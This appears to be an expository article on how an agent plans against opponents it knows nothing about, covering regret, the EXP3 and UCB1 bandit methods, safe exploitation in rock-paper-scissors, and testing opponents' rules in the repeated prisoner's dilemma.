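# Exploring and exploiting unknown opponents: how an agent plans without prior information about the others

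## What the agent knows, what it wants and how its play is judged

Planning against unknown opponents means choosing actions well when one cannot predict in advance how other agents will behave. In this field, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a program. A driver who joins a road full of strangers faces this problem. She has to act before she knows where the other cars are heading or how patient their drivers are, and what she learns depends on what she does. She can find out whether an oncoming driver will give way by nosing out at a junction, but not by waiting for the car to pass.

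*Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) gives a modern version of the example, in which an autonomous car must reach its destination among human drivers and cars running another company's software. At each moment the car can exploit, acting to earn the most given what it has learned so far, or explore, acting to learn about the others even though it expects to earn less now. Researchers call each of these others an opponent even when nobody is hostile. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017), for example, uses the word for any other agent, cooperative or adversarial.

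Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, split the value of an action into the payoff the agent expects given what it knows now and the value of the information the action provides, which depends on how that information could change later decisions. A test has no information value to the driver if she would do the same thing whatever the result. Testing other agents can also change how they behave. If a driver noses out every morning, for example, the regulars on that road may learn to expect it. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier therefore also count the effect of an action on what the others do next.

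### What "no prior information" can mean

Zhu and Lin's agent has to plan "without any prior information" about its opponents, a phrase that covers at least three quite different states of ignorance.

The mildest form of lacking prior information is to have no data on this particular opponent. A poker program facing a stranger may still know plenty about poker players in general. It can begin by assuming that the stranger plays as theory recommends, then adjust its model towards the moves it sees. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey by Albrecht and Stone (2017), describes this approach. The program relies mostly on its opening assumption in the first hands, when it has little other information.

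Another kind of agent starts from a list of opponent types, each a complete strategy that an opponent may be following. The agent's belief is the probability it gives to each type, which it revises as it observes moves. An agent without prior information starts with equal probabilities. In Zhu and Lin's grid-map experiments, every empty cell is a possible destination for every other agent, and each type takes a shortest path to one of those cells, with an occasional random step. An 18 by 18 map gives 218 types for each opponent, all equally likely at the start.

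Even with equal probabilities, the list of possible opponents contains a lot of prior information, because everyone on it has a destination and nobody is trying to ram anyone. Zhu and Lin also assume that opponents ignore the history of play and do not learn during it, which they admit is a "strong assumption".

Suppose a driver meets the same commuter at the same junction every morning and considers two types: a polite one, who gives way nine times in ten, and a pushy one, who gives way three times in ten. She initially gives each a probability of one half. If the commuter gives way on the first morning, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the polite type to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75. But suppose the commuter actually gives way half the time. If he gives way on ten of the first twenty mornings, the odds in favour of the pushy type are about 4,800 to 1, so the driver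 is almost certain of a type that is wrong. Albrecht and Stone count this among the weaknesses of reasoning with types, because a belief is not expressive enough to show that the list of types is mistaken. The probabilities of the listed types must add up to one, so the type that fits best gets nearly all of the probability even if it fits badly.

An agent can also try to assume nothing about its opponents. The planner in *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) works without any constraint on the class of adversaries it may face, and those adversaries may adapt to it. Even then, some assumption remains. The gambler in *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Dani and Hayes, 2006) knows nothing about a slot machine's payouts except that they lie within fixed bounds. Without the bounds, one disastrous round could outweigh all the others. Nobody can guarantee such an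 agent a high payoff, since its opponent may be as harmful as the rules permit. A theorist can only guarantee that it will do well relative to some benchmark, usually one from game theory.

### States, rounds and strategies

The simplest model, a Markov decision process, has no opponent. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and fixed probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. An example is a driver alone at night among traffic lights that switch at random. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round, as when two friends play rock-paper-scissors a hundred times. In a stochastic game, also called a Markov game, play moves between states, and the players' actions together influence which state comes next, as with several cars crossing a grid of streets. A repeated game is a stochastic game with a single state.

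A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the driver knew the strategies of all the others, and those strategies took account only of the present state, she could treat the other cars much as she treats the weather. Write P(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability that state s leads to state s′ when she does a and the others do b, and π(b | s) for the probability that they do b. Then her own actions lead from state to state with the probabilities

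P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) · π(b | s)

and, as Zhu and Lin point out, the stochastic game has become a Markov decision process, which standard methods solve. What stands in her way is that she does not know π.

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against one particular opponent strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always plays rock is paper. Paper is also the best response to someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round on average against that opponent.

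### Playing safe, and what safety costs

Some games allow an agent to protect itself without knowing anything about its opponent. These are the two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. Each has a game value, the average payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. If u(x, y) is the agent's expected payoff when it plays strategy x and the opponent plays y, the value, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) sets it out, is

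v* = max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y)

In the first expression the agent commits to a strategy and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. In the second the opponent commits first. The two expressions are equal, so a player loses nothing by announcing a good strategy in advance. An equilibrium strategy guarantees the agent at least v* against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and playing each move with probability 1/3 guarantees it.

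Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that security. It is the amount above the game value that a perfectly informed opponent could win against the strategy. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it as the game value minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 per round, and the player who plays rock half the time has an exploitability of 0.25.

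In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy earns nothing on average, even against a friend who always plays rock. To earn more, the agent must move towards a best response, which makes it exploitable. Safe exploitation means departing from the equilibrium strategy to earn more while keeping the possible expected loss under a stated limit. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) calls a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε, and defines a strategy's gain as what it earns above the game value against a model of the opponent.

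Against the half-rock player, playing paper every time gains 0.25 per round, but the agent can lose a full point per round if its model is wrong or the opponent adapts. If the agent will risk losing no more than 0.1 per round, it can instead play paper 13 times in 30, rock 10 and scissors 7. This mix gains 0.05 per round against the half-rock player and loses at most 0.1 against any other opponent.

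### Regret

Exploitability concerns the worst that could happen. Regret concerns what did happen. Suppose that over n rounds the agent played a₁, …, aₙ while the opponent played b₁, …, bₙ. The external regret is the total that the best single fixed strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus what the agent earned:

Rₙ = max_a Σₜ u(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ)

with both sums running over the rounds t = 1 to n. (Allowing the fixed strategy to randomise would not raise the maximum.) Let the opponent play rock, rock, paper, rock, scissors and the agent scissors, paper, paper, rock, rock. The agent loses once, wins twice and draws twice, for a total of 1. Paper in every round would have earned 2, and no other fixed move would have done as well, so the regret is 1.

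Learning involves some regret, but the regret should grow more slowly than the number of rounds, n. Such regret is called sublinear, and its average per round, Rₙ/n, shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of √n is 10 after 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. An agent whose regret is 0.1 × n is still losing 0.1 per round at the end and, in that sense, has not learned.

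In a repeated zero-sum game, an agent with sublinear regret earns at least the game value per round in the long run. The opponent's moves over n rounds form a mixture of actions, and against any mixture the best fixed action earns at least the game value on average. Sublinear regret means that any shortfall between the agent's average payoff and that action's shrinks to zero. If the opponent's mixture is exploitable, the agent earns more than the game value.

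An agent with no regret may still miss large gains. If an opponent plays rock, paper, scissors over and over in that order, a player who noticed the pattern would win every round. But every fixed move earns exactly zero against him over complete cycles, so an agent that also earned zero would have no regret.

### Why an opponent is not a slot machine

Much of the theory of exploration concerns a gambler who repeatedly chooses which of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to play. She gets bandit feedback, meaning she sees only the result of the action she took, not what the other actions would have produced. In the classic version of this multi-armed bandit problem, each machine pays out at random from a distribution that never changes, so her first result from a machine is as informative about its future payouts as her thousandth.

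An opponent's behaviour need not stay fixed in this way. Drivers learn, get tired or change their minds. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call learning a best response to such agents the central challenge of their field, because the best response changes as the others adapt. If the others do not adapt, single-agent methods are enough.

An opponent may also react to the agent's play. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, extend the gambler's problem to a rigged casino, whose owner sets the payout of every machine in every round, perhaps maliciously. An owner whose payouts do not depend on the gambler's past choices is an oblivious adversary, and one who adapts to them is non-oblivious. Regret is hard to interpret against a non-oblivious owner, because he might have set different payouts if she had put every coin in one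 machine. The total she compares herself with is therefore one she might never have received. Policy regret, which will be needed for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, takes such reactions into account. Even an oblivious owner can exploit a gambler whose rule involves no chance, because he can simulate her choices beforehand and set the payouts against her, so she has to randomise.

Finally, an opponent, unlike a slot machine, may have a motive to deceive. A poker player may bluff recklessly in a few small pots so that a learning opponent thinks she is reckless, then bet a strong hand in a large pot. The data from the small pots are accurate, but she chose her play there for its effect on the learner. Exploration is also visible, so a player who tries something odd to see what happens reveals something about herself to the other players.

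### What the agent sees, whether the opponent reacts, whether interests conflict

These problems differ most in what the agent can observe, whether the opponent reacts to the agent's play, and whether their interests conflict.

In chess both players see the whole board and every move. Poker hides the other player's cards. In robot soccer, as Albrecht and Stone note, a player may have to infer even the actions of the others, for instance a pass from the changing positions of the ball and players. An agent with bandit feedback observes only its own payoff. What an agent observes determines how much it needs to explore. A rock-paper-scissors player who sees the opponent's hand can work out what each of her three moves would have earned that round. If she saw only her score and did not know the rules, she would have to try each move to learn its worth.

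It is easy to confuse an opponent that reacts to the agent with one whose strategy changes over time. An opponent who always copies the agent's last move is reacting, but the rule he follows never changes. Another opponent's strategy may drift with the seasons, regardless of what the agent does. When a strategy changes, old evidence goes out of date, either gradually or, if the opponent switches abruptly, all at once. When an opponent reacts, a test can affect later rounds, because he may keep responding to it for a long time.

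Where interests conflict completely, the agent can fall back on an equilibrium strategy. Elsewhere that refuge is much less use. A driver who assumed that every other car would do her the greatest possible harm would never leave the kerb, although most of those drivers want to avoid a collision as much as she does and merely want to go first. Nor does full agreement settle the matter. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier discuss a "penalty game" in which both players always receive the same payoff, and k is a negative number:

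| | A plays a0 | A plays a1 | A plays a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B plays b0** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **B plays b1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **B plays b2** | k | 0 | 10 |

Two outcomes are best for both players, and nothing in the game favours one over the other. If A aims for the top left corner while B aims for the bottom right, both get the penalty. A cautious player takes the middle action, whose payoff is never negative and never more than 2.

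## Rock-paper-scissors when only one's own results are seen

The opponent again plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Playing each move a third of the time, the equilibrium strategy, earns nothing on average against him, while always playing paper earns an average of 0.25 points a round, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. The agent does not know how he plays, and after each round she learns only whether she won, drew or lost.

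A player who sees only her own results loses no information if she knows the rules, because she can work out her opponent's move from her own move and the result. The problem becomes a bandit problem only if she doesn't know the rules. For example, she might have three unlabelled buttons, one for each move, and a screen that shows her score.

### Learning from scores alone

The standard method is EXP3, short for exponential exploration-exploitation. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, presents it for costs between 0 and 1, so let a win cost 0, a draw 0.5 and a loss 1. Against the half-rock player, paper then costs 0.375 a round on average, rock 0.5 and scissors 0.625. The agent keeps a running total L(a) of the estimated costs of each button a, starting from zero, and repeats three steps:

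1. She turns the totals into probabilities, p(a) = exp(−η L(a)) / Σ_b exp(−η L(b)), so that a button with a lower total gets a higher probability.
2. She presses a button drawn at random with these probabilities and sees its cost.
3. She divides that cost by the probability she had given the button and adds the result to the button's total. The other totals stay as they are.

The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets how strongly results change the probabilities. For three buttons and 100 rounds, Seldin's formula gives about 0.086. Suppose the agent starts with scissors and loses. Each button had probability 1/3, so the total for scissors rises by 1 / (1/3) = 3, and the probabilities for rock, paper and scissors become 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28. If she then wins with paper, she adds 0 to its total and the probabilities stay the same. If she next draws with rock, she adds 0.5 / 0.36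 ≈ 1.4 to its total, and the probabilities become 0.33, 0.38 and 0.29, which makes paper the most likely choice.

The division in the third step makes up for the costs she did not see. If she presses a button with probability 0.28, she sees its cost in only about 28% of rounds, so dividing by 0.28 counts each cost she sees about 3.6 times. Averaged over her random draw, the estimate for every button equals its true cost in that round, even though she sees the cost of only the button she pressed.

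The random draw also makes her explore. No probability ever falls to zero, and a button's total rises only when she presses it. While she neglects scissors, its total stays the same and the other two totals grow, so the probability of scissors rises until she tries it again. Some versions of EXP3 also play uniformly at random some of the time, but the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows that the algorithm works without this.

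With A actions and T rounds, Seldin proves that the expected regret is at most

ln A / η + η A T / 2

The first term comes from starting with equal probabilities and moving away from them slowly. The second comes from noisy estimates, to which a large η overreacts. The best η balances the two and gives √(2TA ln A). Payoffs run from −1 to 1, so one unit of cost is worth two points and the bound doubles in points. At 10,000 rounds it is about 513, so the agent can expect at least 1,987 of the 2,500 points on offer. At 100 rounds it is about 51, with only 25 points on offer, so the bound does not rule out a loss. It guarantees an expected profit against this opponent only after about 420 rounds. The agent may well be ahead sooner, since the bound has to hold for the worst sequence of costs.

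No algorithm can improve much on this in general. To show why, Seldin considers a bandit whose buttons are all equally good except for one, which is better by an amount of order √(A/T). An agent who presses each button about T/A times cannot tell this game from one in which all the buttons are equal, and missing the better button for T rounds reduces her total reward by an amount of order √(AT). EXP3's bound is larger than this by a factor of √(ln A), which is 1.05 for three buttons.

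If an agent is sure that the opponent's mix never changes, she can use a method whose regret grows only with the logarithm of T. One such method, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to each action's average reward so far and picks the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as she tries the action more often. Against the half-rock player, Seldin's bound on UCB1's regret is about 1,330 points at 10,000 rounds, worse than EXP3's, but at a million rounds it is about 2,000, compared with about 5,100 for EXP3. UCB1 doesn't randomize, so its guarantee no longer holds against an opponent who knows the method and sets out to beat it.

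### What the opponent's moves are worth

An agent who knows the rules and sees the opponent's hand can add the true costs of all three moves to their totals in every round, with no division. This is the Hedge algorithm, from which EXP3 derives, and its bound is √(2T ln A), or about 296 points at 10,000 rounds. The bound is √3 times larger when she sees only her own score. With the opponent's hand visible, she doesn't need to explore, because she learns the same amount whichever move she plays.

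In an intermediate case, the agent sees the opponent's moves but does not know the payoffs. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) studies this case, using "bandit feedback" to include seeing the opponent's move. The agent keeps a table with a cell for each pair of moves. Each cell holds the average payoff she has seen there plus a bonus, as in UCB1, that shrinks with each visit. She then plays the equilibrium strategy of this optimistic table. If the table overstates the true payoffs, its game value is at least the true one, and her expected shortfall in a round is at most the expected bonus in the cell that the two players land on. That visit also shrinks the bonus, so the same overestimate cannot keep causing large shortfalls. Her regret is of order √(mkT), up to logarithmic factors, where m and k are the two players' numbers of moves, even against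 an opponent who knows the table and her strategy.

The optimism has to be deterministic. A popular alternative, Thompson sampling, draws one possible table at random from the agent's current belief and plays as if it were true. O'Donoghue and colleagues built a game in which this fails, with payoffs to the agent as follows:

| | She plays 1 | She plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **He plays 1** | r | 0 |
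| **He plays 2** | 0 | −1 |

A player using Thompson sampling thinks r is equally likely to be 1 or −1. It is actually 1, and the opponent, who knows this, always plays his second move. When she draws r = 1, she plays her first move and loses nothing. When she draws r = −1, she mixes her two moves equally. So she plays her second move in a quarter of all rounds and loses a point each time. The opponent never plays his first move, so she never sees r, and after 10,000 rounds she has lost about 2,500 points. With a single decision-maker, Thompson sampling has large regret only in rounds that also provide information, but an informed opponent can win points without revealing any. K-learning, a second optimistic method in the paper, never learns r either, but it loses nothing because it plays the first move every time.

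In O'Donoghue and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors tests, which ran for 1,000 rounds with noisy payoffs, the two optimistic methods beat EXP3 head to head, and Thompson sampling lost heavily to an opponent who always made the best reply. But the researchers measure regret against the game value, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. Against the opponent who plays rock half the time, their agent would learn the rules, settle on playing each move a third of the time and average no more than zero, whereas EXP3 would drift towards paper.

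In another of their experiments, an agent with ten actions faced a "nature" player that picked one of five outcomes each round and changed their probabilities every 50 rounds. EXP3 earned more on average, 1.09 per round compared with 0.94 for K-learning, but its return was negative 9.0% of the time, versus 0.7% for K-learning. When an opponent that played best responses replaced nature, K-learning earned 0.42 and EXP3 0.18.

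An agent who sees the opponent's moves but doesn't know the payoff table can still aim to match the best fixed action instead of the game value. In *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) separate learning the payoffs from learning how to play. After the opponent plays rock, their agent uses an optimistic estimate of the table to work out what each of her moves would have earned against rock. She then passes these estimated payoffs to a full-information method such as Hedge. Her regret is Hedge's regret plus a term for learning the table. Ordinary Thompson sampling failed here too when they paired it with the full-information method regret matching, and they fixed this by building an optimistic estimate from several random draws instead of one. On random games with 50 moves a side, their methods needed less than a tenth as many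 rounds as conventional ones to reach the same average regret.

### Keeping the safety of the equilibrium strategy

Unlike equal mixing, EXP3 can lose an amount of order √T while it learns if the opponent offers nothing to exploit or sets traps. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for an agent who sees only her own results. Under certain conditions, it keeps her expected loss to a small constant and still wins an amount proportional to T from a weak opponent. It blends the equilibrium strategy with a learner much like EXP3, and it adapts Phased Aggression, which Even-Dar and colleagues designed in 2008 for agents with full information.

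In every round the agent follows the learner's strategy with probability α and the equilibrium strategy with probability 1 − α. At the start α is 1/R, where R = √(2T ln A)/δ and δ is the smallest probability that the equilibrium strategy gives to any action. In rock-paper-scissors δ is 1/3, so for 10,000 rounds R is about 445 and she follows the learner in about one round in 445. As in EXP3, she uses her own scores to estimate how each of the three buttons would have scored. When the equilibrium strategy's estimated total falls more than 2R behind that of the best fixed action, she doubles α and begins a new phase, resetting the learner and the totals. Once α reaches 1, she plays EXP3 alone.

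The gains from earlier phases offset nearly all of the possible loss in the next. Within a phase, the learner's estimated regret is at most R. The learner has weight α = 2^(k−1)/R in phase k, so the blend can fall behind the equilibrium strategy by at most 2^(k−1) in that phase. A phase ends only when the equilibrium strategy trails the best action by more than 2R. The learner is within R of the best action, so it is then ahead of the equilibrium strategy by more than R, and the blend has gained at least αR = 2^(k−1) over that strategy. Before phase k, the agent has therefore gained at least 1 + 2 + … + 2^(k−2) = 2^(k−1) − 1, which covers all but 1 of the most she can lose in phase k.

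The player's expected loss exceeds that of the equilibrium strategy by at most 1 in total, however long the game lasts, or by at most two points when payoffs run from −1 to 1. In a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy expects to lose nothing, so two points is the most she can expect to lose. Her regret against the best fixed action is of order √T/δ, up to logarithms. Against opponents who do not react to her, she therefore wins in proportion to T whenever their play is exploitable. An opponent who reacts could switch to equilibrium play as soon as she starts winning.

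The constants matter a great deal in a short game. In cost terms, the equilibrium strategy falls 0.125 a round behind paper against the half-rock player, so in a game of 10,000 rounds the first phase lasts about 7,100 rounds, until the strategy is 889 behind. The agent mixes equally for nearly the whole game and can expect to win fewer than ten of the 2,500 points, while EXP3 guarantees 1,987. In a game of ten million rounds, she would finish all the cautious phases in a little over three million and then exploit freely. Caution therefore gives up little only in a very long game or against a much weaker opponent. The agent must also know T in advance, since R depends on it.

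Müller and colleagues' guarantee requires that the equilibrium strategy use every action. In the cautious phases, at least half of the agent's play follows this strategy, so she keeps exploring and presses each button with probability at least δ/2, where δ is the smallest probability the strategy gives any button. No single estimate can then exceed 2/δ, which is 6 in rock-paper-scissors. If the safe strategy always pressed the same button, she would learn nothing from it about the other buttons.

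Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, had already shown that this obstacle is fundamental. In his example, a company tries out new strategies but wants an especially small regret if its existing one turns out to be best. If its worst-case regret against the existing strategy is B, then its worst-case regret against some other strategy is at least of order AT/B, so a constant B forces a regret proportional to T. The conflict disappears with full information, because the company would see how the alternatives were doing without trying them.

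Müller and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with constant regret against the safe strategy must, for some sequence of costs, have regret of order √(T/δ) against the best action, which grows as δ shrinks. The hard case is when the safe strategy almost always presses one button and the other is very slightly better, because the agent cannot press the better button often enough to detect the difference. Their algorithm's bound of √T/δ is larger than this lower bound, and they close the gap, up to logarithmic factors, only for costs drawn at random from fixed distributions.

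If the equilibrium strategy leaves out some actions, the agent can run the algorithm on the remaining ones. She keeps her protection but can exploit the opponent only with those actions. Müller and colleagues did this in Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which each player holds one card, using a version of the algorithm for games of several steps. They compared this blend of equilibrium play and learning with pure equilibrium play and with the learner alone, running each test five times over 1,000 rounds. Both the blend and the equilibrium strategy won money against the learner alone. Another opponent played the equilibrium strategy except that he always bluffed with the lowest card. Against him, the equilibrium strategy won nothing. The blend also won nothing at first, but then began to win at nearly the best possible rate. The learner alone reached the same rate after an initial loss. It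 did better than the blend against a very weak opponent, who played at random half the time, because it could use actions that the equilibrium strategy leaves out.

The blend began to gain rapidly within 1,000 rounds in these runs, much sooner than the rock-paper-scissors arithmetic suggests. But all the learners had the same learning rate, proportional to 1/√T, instead of the separate rates in the theorem, so the runs are better evidence for the pattern than for its timing.

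Later work relaxes some of these conditions but needs more feedback or gives a weaker guarantee. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) drops the requirement that the safe strategy use every action, but its agent must see the losses of all actions. In *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), the agent chooses several items at once and sees the loss of each item chosen, and its regret against the safe strategy grows with the logarithm of T instead of staying constant. The same paper cites a limit on all such methods, proved by Even-Dar and colleagues. Even with full information and only two actions, an algorithm whose regret against the best action is strictly of order √T must, in the worst case, also have regret of order √T against equal mixing. The logarithmic factors in Müller and colleagues' bound are thus part of what an algorithm gives up to be safe.

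### Beating habits without seeing the score

In the reverse case, the agent sees the opponent's moves but never her own score, and does not know the rules. She can still avoid losing in a symmetric game. A "copycat" method by Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz keeps the number of rounds in which she plays i against his j close to the number in which she plays j against his i. Her wins and losses then roughly cancel, whatever the rules.

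Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, showed that the agent can do far better against some predictable opponents. The easiest one they consider always plays the move that beats the agent's previous one. She presses each button once and learns from his next moves what beats each of them. From then on she knows what he will play and what beats it, so in rock-paper-scissors she wins every round after the fourth.

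Another opponent commits the gambler's fallacy: he thinks the move the agent has played least often is overdue, and plays whatever beats it. The agent presses all three buttons once, and his move in round 3 must beat the third button, the only one still unused. She then presses all three again, leaving the move he played in round 3 until last, so in round 6 he plays the move that beats it. She presses the first two buttons once more each, which makes the third overdue. She never presses the third button again, so from round 9 he always plays the move that beats it, and she wins every round with the move he played in round 6.

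A third opponent repeats a winning move and switches, in a fixed order, after a loss or a draw. Against him, there are at most 13 rounds that the agent does not win. Blum and Dutz cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people played roughly this way, tending to repeat a winning move and to go from rock to paper to scissors after a loss. Their list also includes an opponent who plays whatever would have done best against all the agent's past moves. This is sensible against someone whose mix of moves never changes, but the agent can easily beat an opponent who does it, and she would be just as easy to beat if she played this way herself.

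Predicting these opponents is easier than learning how to beat them. For rock-paper-scissors, the agent can list every possible payoff table with every order in which the opponent might break ties, about 118,000 combinations. She predicts his move by a majority vote of the combinations still on the list, then removes those that were wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the list, so she makes at most 16 mistakes. But she can predict his move without knowing what beats it. Blum and Dutz give a game with six moves in which a wrong payoff table predicts the opponent perfectly, yet an agent who relies on it loses two rounds in three and draws the other. Their methods therefore make the opponent reveal the winning replies.

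The methods depend on strong assumptions. The opponent knows the rules and plays without randomness, and the agent knows his habit, or at least a list of possible habits that one procedure can handle. Every result is a win, a draw or a loss, and every move beats some other move and loses to another. The half-rock player does not meet the condition on randomness. Since he ignores what the agent does, she cannot learn from his moves which button beats rock, and without her score she cannot exploit him. The same is true of someone who plays rock every time, although EXP3, which uses only scores, would soon beat him.

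An agent may be unable to guarantee a gain even when the opponent has only a few possible habits. Suppose he either always plays the best reply to her last move or always plays the worst, and she does not know which. The first opponent in ordinary rock-paper-scissors behaves exactly like the second in a version with wins and losses swapped. Whatever beats him in one case loses in the other, so she cannot guarantee an average above zero, even though she could beat either opponent nearly every round if she knew which she faced.

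## The prisoner's dilemma: finding out an opponent's rule by testing it

An agent playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who ignores her play loses only one round to a bad experiment. If the opponent responds to what she does, a bad experiment can also lower her score in every later round. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each scores 3, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. A player scores more in the current round by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if she meets the same opponent repeatedly, defecting may lower her total score, because he may defect in return.

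### A test that cannot be undone

Suppose the agent knows that her opponent either always cooperates or is a punisher, who cooperates until she defects once and then defects for ever. Game theorists call the punisher's rule the grim trigger. The agent discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 a round, so a point next round is worth 0.9 points now, and a point in every round for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

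If she always cooperates, she scores 3 a round against either opponent, worth 30. If she always defects, she scores 5 a round against the unconditional cooperator, worth 50. Against the punisher she scores 5 once and 1 a round from then on, worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Once she has defected, continuing to defect is optimal against either opponent. If q is the probability that he is a punisher, defecting is worth 50 − 36q on average, which is more than 30 only if q is below 20/36, or about 0.56.

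In most exploration problems, a patient agent explores more, because the loss from a test is fixed while the benefit of the knowledge continues. Here the loss from a failed test also continues. Defecting gains her 2 points in every round against the cooperator and loses her 2 in every round after the first against the punisher. With a discount factor γ, testing is worthwhile if q, the probability that she faces the punisher, is below 1/(2γ). The threshold falls from 0.56 at γ = 0.9 to 0.505 at γ = 0.99 and approaches 0.5 as γ approaches 1, so patience makes her slightly less willing to test.

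She can't learn her opponent's rule by waiting, because both possible opponents cooperate as long as she does. After a thousand rounds of cooperation, her belief is the same as at the start, so if the test is worth making, she should make it in the first round. If q is 0.6, she should never make it, since defecting gives her an expected total of 28.4 and cooperating gives her 30. Being told his rule in advance would raise her expected total to 38, but she can't gain those 8 points by testing him herself.

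Powers and Shoham use the same pair of opponents in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* to show that no learning strategy can earn the best-response value against both, which also rules out a guarantee of low policy regret. In their version, the lone defector scores 4 instead of 5. A successful test then gains 1 point a round and a failed one still loses 2, so a very patient agent should test only if q is below a third.

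### Looking several moves ahead

Many opponents forgive, and the agent loses much less by testing them. A player who follows tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. Suppose the opponent either plays tit-for-tat or always cooperates. The agent could test him by defecting in round 1 and cooperating in round 2. If he plays tit-for-tat, he defects in round 2 and cooperates again from round 3. She scores 5, then 0, then 3 a round, which is worth 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3, or 0.7 less than the 30 she would get by always cooperating. If he always cooperates, she can defect from round 3 on. She then scores 5, then 3, then 5 a round, which is worth 48.2.

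The test is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the opponent always cooperates is above about 4%. At a discount factor of 0.99, this threshold falls to about 0.5%. A more patient agent has more reason to test because the loss from testing stays below 1 point, while the gain grows as future rounds count for more.

The agent also has to plan her move after the test, because she must choose in round 2 before she sees her opponent's reaction. If she defects again, she scores 50 in total against the unconditional cooperator but only 27.8 against tit-for-tat. She should defect again only if she thinks the chance that he always cooperates is above 46%. Otherwise she should cooperate in round 2.

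Carmel and Markovitch built agents that plan tests in this way. Their 1996 paper, *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, treats the opponent as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state prescribes the opponent's move, and the agent's move determines the next state. An unconditional cooperator needs one state. Tit-for-tat and the grim trigger each need two, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Tit-for-tat leaves the defecting state when the agent cooperates, while the grim trigger never leaves it. Their algorithm infers an automaton from the opponent's recorded responses and then finds the best strategy against it.

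A single inferred automaton can mislead the agent. If she has always cooperated, the record fits an unconditional cooperator, a tit-for-tat player and a punisher equally well. Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, therefore give the agent a mixed model, a belief over several automata. The agent looks ahead and counts both the long-run payoff and the information value of each action. The tit-for-tat calculation above is a small example of this lookahead. In larger games, such as route planning among many vehicles, an exact search through the possible beliefs soon becomes infeasible.

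In their experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, lookahead exploration did better than other ways of exploring. A year earlier, Carmel and Markovitch (1997) found in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* that an agent that models its rivals beat both non-adaptive agents and reinforcement learners, and that exploration significantly improved the modelling agent. An agent that explores at random sooner or later defects against a punisher, whatever it believes about the opponent. Lookahead can avoid this mistake, but only if the mixed model includes the punisher's automaton and gives it enough weight.

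### Opponents who remember a fixed number of rounds

An agent can avoid listing possible automata by assuming that her opponent's move depends only on the last K rounds and that his rule stays the same. Some limit of this kind is necessary. Powers and Shoham point out that if he could react to the whole history of play, she could learn nothing certain about him in a single repeated game, because each history occurs only once.

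Under this assumption the repeated game becomes a Markov decision process whose states are the possible records of the last K rounds. Tit-for-tat has K = 1, and only the agent's own last move matters. If she has just cooperated, he will cooperate. She can then cooperate, score 3 and stay in this state, or defect, score 5 and move to the state after defection. If she has just defected, he will defect. She can then cooperate, score 0 and return to the first state, or defect again, score 1 and stay. With a discount factor of 0.9, the state after cooperation is worth 30 to her. The state after defection is worth 27, because her best plan there is to cooperate, score 0 once and return to the first state.

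The grim trigger also fits this description with K = 1. The punisher cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round and defects otherwise. Once he has defected, the agent can never return to mutual cooperation, which is the best state.

The number of states grows quickly with the opponent's memory. Each round of a game with two players and two actions has four possible outcomes, so an opponent who remembers K rounds can have 4^K possible records. If the opponent looks only at the agent's moves, there are 2^K. *Planning Against Fictitious Players in Repeated Normal Form Games* (Munoz de Cote and Jennings, 2010) uses this smaller count.

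| Rounds remembered | States if he looks at her moves only | States if he looks at both players' moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

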